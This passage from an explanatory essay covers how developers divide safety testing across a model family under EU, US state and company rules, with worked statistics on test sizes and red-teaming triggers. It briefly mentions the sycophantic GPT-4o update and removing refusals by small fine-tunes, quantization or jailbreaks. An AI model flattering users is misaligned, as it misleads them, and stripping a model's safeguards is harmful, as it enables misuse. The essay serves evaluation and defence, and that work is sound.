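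| Harmful manipulation | Anthropic's summary describes no test of its ability to persuade | Unclear |

Haiku's lighter cyber safeguards don't automatically disqualify it. A known difference counts against a model only if it could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the lighter safeguards are unlikely to do that because Haiku is so much worse at hacking. Haiku's greater vulnerability to prompt injection is less clear-cut, because it could matter if companies give Haiku control of important systems.

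Sonnet 5.5 is a harder case for biology, because it is nearly as capable as Opus 5.5 overall and has lighter biology safeguards. It would qualify only if Anthropic is right that Sonnet is much worse at helping to develop new weapons. The Code would then excuse Sonnet from outside testing in biology based on Anthropic's own estimate, even though outside testing would be a good way to check that estimate.

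### When someone else changes the model

The guidelines treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as an indicator of this, so the company becomes a provider if its training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

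If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for other general-purpose models.

The bank's fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. A third of S's training computation is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If the bank fully fine-tunes S on 50 million tokens of transcripts, it uses about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is 100,000 times less. The hosting company that makes Q uses even less if its method involves no training.

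The European Commission gives sensible reasons for a relative threshold. The same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number would be stricter for those who modify large models. The Commission also argues that the original developer of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change the risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold spares most companies from a heavy regulatory burden when they adapt existing models.

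However, computation is a very poor measure of changes in safety. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples. Someone who does the same to S would use only a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach the threshold. The threshold is only an indicator, and the guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards itself significantly changed the systemic risk. But the FAQ describes the one-third figure as the point at which modifiers become providers, and most companies will probably rely on that.

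*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, proposes using changes in behaviour instead of computation. This would fit the evidence on fine-tuning better, but it would take more work. A modifier can estimate computation in a few minutes, whereas it would have to test its model's behaviour just to find out whether the law applied to it.

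A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, assess the risk and reduce it.

The rules may apply differently to fine-tuning through the developer's own service because, under the guidelines, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the bank uploads its transcripts and the developer keeps the weights of T, the developer may count as having modified the model. T would then be another version of the developer's model, and the duty to keep assessing that model would cover T.

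### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers frontier models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

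The law largely lets these large developers decide what "substantially modified" means, but their published safety frameworks must explain how they decide. This is flexible and gives outsiders a stated standard to hold a company to, but a company can set the standard so high that few updates meet it. A small model trained separately with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations doesn't count as a frontier model, however much it learned from one.

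New York's legislature tried to cover such models in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 included any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. S would still have been exempt, because training it would take about 400,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor at half its peak speed, or roughly $1 million at $2.50 an hour. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the $5 million test shows what the legislature wanted but may not reflect what developers must now do.

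The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A threshold based only on a model's own training computation has the same weakness in federal law as in California law, because distillation can produce a capable model with much less computation.

### What triggers a new assessment under company policies?

The companies' own policies are more specific about updates and smaller models. They change often, so the dates matter.

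OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities increase significantly and unexpectedly. A change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning, is covered if the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer apply. Otherwise OpenAI can keep relying on those reports. The rule for distilled models is slightly circular because OpenAI has to test a model to discover an unexpected increase, so in practice it has to use automated tests that need few resources to detect one.

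Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework similarly requires a further risk assessment for a later version of a model if the company judges that it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. For an update that meets neither condition, the company can rely on the earlier assessment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a numerical trigger for testing. Under the 2025 versions, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model to have one. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. A fixed number is harder to dispute than a phrase such as "material increase", but a model's dangerous abilities don't increase in proportion to computation. In February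 2026, Anthropic reorganised the policy around regular risk reports. Its practice of skipping uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier relies more on the company's judgement than the numerical trigger did.

The triggers in all three policies are mostly about capability. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model much more sycophantic but not notably more capable, so it probably wouldn't have triggered a new assessment under any of them. The EU Code is better because it also covers changes in behaviour. A developer must update its Model Report if such a change seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed version, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. But these rules cover only systemic risks, and a chatbot that flatters its users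 may not count as one.

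## How should a limited testing budget be divided?

Laws and company policies determine which versions a developer has to assess, but mostly let the developer decide how much testing each one gets. The right division depends on what the developer wants to know. If it wants to estimate how much everyday harm its users encounter, it should usually focus on the version people use most. To rule out severe misuse, it should put most of its effort into the version that would help an attacker most, even if hardly anyone uses it.

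### Everyday harm

Suppose a developer offers a model in three sizes and can afford to grade 10,000 test answers. It wants to estimate the share of all answers that break its rules,

*H* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>,

where *w* is each version's share of use and *p* its failure rate. The standard rule for dividing a sample is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes it, each group gets tests in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. When a version simply passes or fails each test, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the number of tests for version *i* is

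*n*<sub>i</sub> = *n* × *w*<sub>i</sub>√(*p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>√(*p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)).

| Version | Share of use | Failure rate | *w*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20% | 1% | 0.0199 | 1,245 |
| Medium | 30% | 2% | 0.0420 | 2,627 |
| Small | 50% | 4% | 0.0980 | 6,128 |

The small version gets 61% of the tests because it is used the most and its results vary the most. The overall failure rate in this example is 2.8%, but a developer that tested only the large version would estimate it at 1%.

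Dividing the tests by usage alone would take about 6% more tests to reach the same precision, while an equal split would take 38% more. So a developer that knows its usage shares but not its failure rates can divide its tests by usage and lose little precision. If some versions cost more to test, it should also divide each version's figure by the square root of the cost per test. It can also give more weight to some uses, such as those by children. Outsiders can't easily apply any of this, because developers rarely publish usage by version and nobody knows how much people use downloaded copies.

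A developer that wants the extra precision must first estimate the failure rates. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a small pilot to measure the spread, followed by Neyman allocation of the remaining budget. But with only 50 pilot tests on each version in the table, there is a 78% chance that at least one version shows no failures, and the formula would then give that version no further tests. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports that the research on TS-Neyman found severe failures of this kind.

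The simplest protection is to give every version a minimum number of tests, as the allocation rule in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result never exceeds 0.5, so no group can get more than five-thirds as many tests as another of the same size.

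Liu and colleagues also use a small model to plan the testing of a larger one. They have the small model answer each question ten times, then group the questions by how much its answers disagree in meaning. They test the larger model on a sample from each group, with more questions from the groups where the small model was less consistent. On average, this saved 22.9% of the expert grading needed for a given precision. Because they test some questions from every group, the estimate stays unbiased even if the small model predicts the larger model's behavior poorly. A developer with a family of models already has a suitable small one. The experiments used questions with known right answers, so the saving could differ when testing refusals.

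### Severe misuse

An attacker doesn't choose a version at random. If *c*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the success rate of version *i* at a dangerous task *t*, with whatever safeguards the attacker can't remove, the figure that matters is

max<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub>(*t*),

the highest rate among the versions the attacker can get. Usage shares play no part in it. A special-purpose hacking model with 0.1% of the use and a failure rate of 4% would get only about 12 of the 10,000 tests above, though it might be the most dangerous version in the family.

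Testing effort should therefore go to the most capable version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes testing such a version with the highest capability settings, the best available tools, and nearly all refusals trained away. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should also consider what capabilities an attacker could add by fine-tuning.

In the invented family, F is the most capable version, but S is the least protected because anyone can download it and train away its refusals. With F, the developer can monitor users and block their requests. A test of F may be enough for both if F falls far below the danger threshold. Otherwise, S needs its own worst-case test before the developer publishes it.

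Sending more and more fixed prompts to every version is a poor substitute for this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model's harm rate is *p* with the hypothesis that it is half of that. If *n* prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 520 prompts and *p* = 1%, the odds fall by a factor of about 14, which is useful evidence. With *p* = 0.1%, they fall by a factor of only 1.3. When *p* is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers can't halve the odds. A developer worried about harm that rare needs better evidence, such as capability tests or skilled red teaming.

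In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unacceptable drop by a factor of nine, the same drop as after about 4,400 clean prompts when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A campaign that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or not, also does little to show which version is worse.

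To judge how strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model lacks a weakness, the developer has to know how often the same testers succeed against a model that has it. Kaur recommends measuring this on a reference model. A developer with several versions may already have one, such as an earlier snapshot with a known flaw, and could give it to the testers without telling them which model it is.

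### Using one version's results to estimate another's

Testing F can reduce the number of tests S needs if the scores of large and small versions are usually correlated. If the correlation in earlier families was *r*, then in a standard linear model, knowing F's score exactly leaves a fraction 1 − *r*<sup>2</sup> of the variance in S's score unexplained.

| Correlation | Variance left | Typical error, if it was 10 points before |
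|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 4.4 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8.7 points |
| 0 | 100% | 10 points |

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 4.4 points. That could be acceptable for a general capability score 30 points below a threshold, but it is too large to tell whether a version breaks the rules in 1% or 2% of its answers. If the developer can test only one more version and the candidates are used equally, it should choose the one with the lowest correlation, because testing that version directly removes the most uncertainty.

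Developers seldom have enough earlier pairs to know the correlation well. With ten pairs and a measured correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the unexplained variance could be from 5% to 61%. A correlation also describes typical cases and can hide rare, large exceptions. For example, most quantized copies may behave much like their originals, but some stop refusing most of the requests their originals refuse.

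General capability is easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. A model's scores on five benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. For newly released models, using only earlier models' data, the error was 4.83 points. A developer could use such predictions to check with few tests that S is generally weaker than F, but the errors are several times larger than the failure rates that matter in many safety tests.

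### How many tests does each version need?

If a version has a failure rate of *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. So if a version passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

Detecting a change between two versions usually takes more tests. For an 80% chance of noticing a rise from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

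*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

prompts. For a rise from 1% to 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. The table includes some of Kaur's figures.

| Aim | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| Show that the failure rate is below 1%, if there are no failures | 299 |
| Show that it is below 0.1%, if there are no failures | about 3,000 |
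| Show that it is below 0.01%, if there are no failures | about 30,000 |
| Notice a rise from 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| Notice a fall from 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Many published benchmarks are too small to detect small differences in failure rate between versions. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference between a version that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time. A developer can reduce the number of prompts needed by giving both versions the same ones and comparing the results prompt by prompt. In the best case, about 800 prompts are enough if the new version fails on every prompt the old one did and on another 1%. The actual reduction will be smaller because models don't fail on exactly the same prompts each time.

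All these numbers are for independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many variations of one request. If prompts come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,300 prompts are equivalent to only about 680 independent ones.

The prompts also have to resemble what users will send. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user messages, and the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. A test that finds no failures therefore puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the benchmark.

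Testing one answer per prompt may not be enough either. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling produced at least one harmful answer to many more prompts than a single sample did. To estimate average behavior in everyday use, developers should usually use extra tests on new prompts. But an attacker can retry the same prompt many times, so developers should repeat each prompt when testing known attacks.

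### Cheaper tests and their limits

A developer can save money by dropping prompts that nearly every model handles in the same way. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, did this for six safety benchmarks with a method from educational testing. They modelled the chance of a safe answer as

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's overall safety, *b* the difficulty of the prompt, and *a* how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Software can then choose each new prompt according to the model's earlier answers.

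Spagliardi and colleagues found that six well-chosen prompts from AIR-Bench's 5,694 were enough to rank ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.91). Three other benchmarks needed 80% to 95% fewer prompts. On HarmBench, 17 of the 400 prompts were enough, but randomly chosen prompts worked just as well. The researchers also made fixed subsets, which are somewhat less accurate but can be used on every model. A fixed subset suits a model family better because every version gets the same prompts.

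But even a correct ranking doesn't measure how often each version fails. A version that passed six randomly chosen prompts could still have a failure rate as high as 39%. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

Previous results can also help testers decide what to test. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that completed tests of earlier models best predicted where a new model would fail. But *ProEval* (2026) warns that a fixed subset of tests can miss failures specific to a model with a different design or safety training. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on more efficient testing, found that methods based on earlier models lose some of their advantage when a new model is very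 different, and that random prompts can then work about as well. A sensible set for comparing versions would include both prompts that earlier versions failed and a fresh random sample, with separate scores for each.

Ling and colleagues also describe staged testing, which stops when the result is clear and passes uncertain cases to a stronger test. This saves a lot of testing when versions differ greatly, but little when they are similar. They stress that comparisons need the same graders, prompts and settings, since otherwise a change of grader could be mistaken for a change in the model.

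### A staged procedure

OpenAI's framework already tests for dangerous capabilities in two stages. Every model it covers gets automated tests, and the company's safety advisers can then ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, adds that some automated tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a new danger level but can't establish that it has. The procedure below extends two-stage testing to behaviour and to versions that other people make.

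**The first step is to list the versions and classify each change.** For ordinary software, *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) recommends listing every variant that will ship and documenting any exclusion. An AI developer should do the same, and record whether each version comes from a new training run, distillation, fine-tuning, compression, or a change of settings or safeguards. *AgentAssay* (2026) suggests reporting the share of supported models that a company has tested. This measure is a useful start, but it counts a version with ten users the same as one with ten million.

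The classification determines which earlier results the developer can reuse. Under OpenAI's framework, a version distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from a model below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. This rule is reasonable for most dangerous capabilities, though quantization can bring back knowledge that a model was trained to forget. Refusals still need testing, since all three changes can weaken them.

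**2. Replaying known attacks.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack testers discover into an automated test that each new release must pass. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which researchers replay the attacks found on each model against all the others. A developer should repeat each attack, since one that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of failing on a single try but only a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

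**3. Every version should get a common set of tests.** These should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, prompt injection, a few open-ended questions and quick capability tests in the dangerous subjects. Excluding grading, 2,300 answers of a thousand tokens each would cost about $92 at Fable 5.2's public price, or about $920 if reasoning made them ten times as long. Smaller models would cost less.

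The set of tests needs more than one measure of each problem. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness tests of models served by outside providers, notes that bias can move from the amount a model recommends to the decision it makes. Similarly, a version might refuse as often as before but give worse answers when it complies.

**4. Start full red teaming when there is a reason.** A completely new flagship should always get it. For other versions, the following would be good triggers:

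- A dangerous-capability score comes close to a threshold, or beats the larger model's score in a relevant subject.
- The failure rate rises by more than chance would explain, and a second run with new prompts confirms the rise.
- An old attack that had stopped working works again.
- The developer publishes the weights, loosens the safeguards or lets the version take more serious actions on its own.
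- Someone discovers a new kind of jailbreak or reports a serious incident.

The second run matters because a large set of tests produces false alarms. If each of 20 categories has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The developer should compare each update with both the previous one and the last version that human testers attacked, because several small rises in a row could each pass unnoticed.

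*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly proposes unscheduled reviews after events such as a new class of jailbreak or a drift in refusals, but warns that too many would strain the staff. The procedure also assumes that the weights stay the same between updates. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that an evaluation normally remains valid until the next update because the weights are fixed. A model that kept learning from its users would need regular tests even without a new release.

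#### The procedure applied to F, S, Q and T

| | F | S | Q | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester** | developer | developer | hosting company | bank |
| **Change** | new training run | distillation from F | 4-bit compression of S | fine-tuning of S |
| **Attacks to replay** | those that beat the previous flagship | those that beat F | those that beat S or F | those that beat S, reworded as bank customers would write |
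| **Focus of the common tests** | everything | refusals, prompt injection, factual errors | differences from S on the same prompts, in every language customers use | differences from S, open-ended questions, banking tasks |
| **Full red teaming** | yes, including a version without refusals | yes, because the weights will be public | only after a trigger | before it can move money or read private accounts |

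S would need less human testing if the developer kept it on its own servers. Because S is small, replayed attacks and the common tests might then be enough, provided the safeguards were good. But the developer is going to publish the weights, so it should do the worst-case fine-tuning first, and also test 4-bit copies if it used unlearning.

The hosting company needs a few hundred to a few thousand prompts for Q, depending on how small a change it wants to detect. Outside researchers may also find Q convenient to test. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes simulated red teaming that used quantized models to save money. According to the paper, compression may have weakened the models' refusals, but people with little money use such copies too. Their use is a good reason to test Q, though a weakness found in Q needs confirming on S before anyone attributes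 it to S. The simulations also showed that emphasising different risks in the instructions can change what testers find, so a fair comparison of versions requires the same instructions for each.

For T, computing power shouldn't be much of an obstacle to an audit. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that developers of fine-tuned models state the failure rate they expect when someone repeats the training, and that auditors repeat it to check that rate. For training jobs like those in the paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing. Access to the data is harder to arrange. The bank can't send its customers' transcripts to an outsider, but an auditor could do the work on the bank's computers. The audit would also address the problem of scores that change from one training run to the next.

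The bank can use a few runs to detect a large drop in safety, but it shouldn't treat the absence of a significant difference as proof that two copies are equally safe. The Gemma study had only three runs per model. With the test it used, no comparison of two models could reach a *p*-value below 0.10, because six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways.

### Concentrate on the flagship or spread the effort?

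One argument for concentrating on the flagship is that attackers will choose the most useful version available. Another is that deep testing takes time. If OpenAI's outside companies had divided their month of attacks on GPT-5.6 equally among three models, each model would have received about ten days. Attacks that beat a robust flagship often also work on related versions, so the testers' findings can still help protect the smaller ones. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models follows much the same reasoning.

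This argument works well for capabilities, but a flagship's resistance to attack is little evidence that smaller versions will resist it too, as OpenAI's jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra and Luna showed. The flagship may also have stronger safeguards than the versions most people use, so a developer that tests only the flagship could know most about its safest product.

Diminishing returns are another argument for spreading the effort. Suppose the chance of finding a particular weakness after *h* hours is 1 − e<sup>−*h*/20</sup>. The first 20 hours on an untested version would have a 63% chance of finding it. Going from 80 to 100 hours on the flagship would add only 1.2 percentage points. If the weaknesses are equally hard to find, the extra hours on the flagship are the better choice only if its weakness would do over 50 times as much harm. That is possible when the flagship can help build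 a weapon and the small model can't, but it is unlikely for prompt injection or bad advice about self-harm.

The best argument against spreading a budget across many versions is that each may get too little testing to reveal problems. If a developer divides 10,000 prompts equally among 20 versions, each gets 500, and the chance of noticing that one version's failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2% is only about one in four. Spreading human testers that widely would be worse, because they would hardly have time to learn how each version behaves.

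This is a strong objection to dividing a fixed number of prompts, but automated prompts are cheap enough that a developer can run more of them. Giving all 20 versions the full 2,300 prompts would take 46,000 answers, which would cost about $18,400 before grading at Fable 5.2's price with long reasoning. The eight-week laboratory trial described earlier took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time, which would cost $480,000 at $20 an hour. The money saved by skipping all these automated tests would therefore pay for less than 4% of one such trial.

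Developers mainly have to ration expert time. It makes sense to spend it first on the flagship, or on a more dangerous special-purpose version if there is one, and to reserve some hours for versions that set off a trigger. When the experts stop finding new kinds of weakness in the flagship, their next day is probably better spent on the most widely used version that no person has yet attacked.
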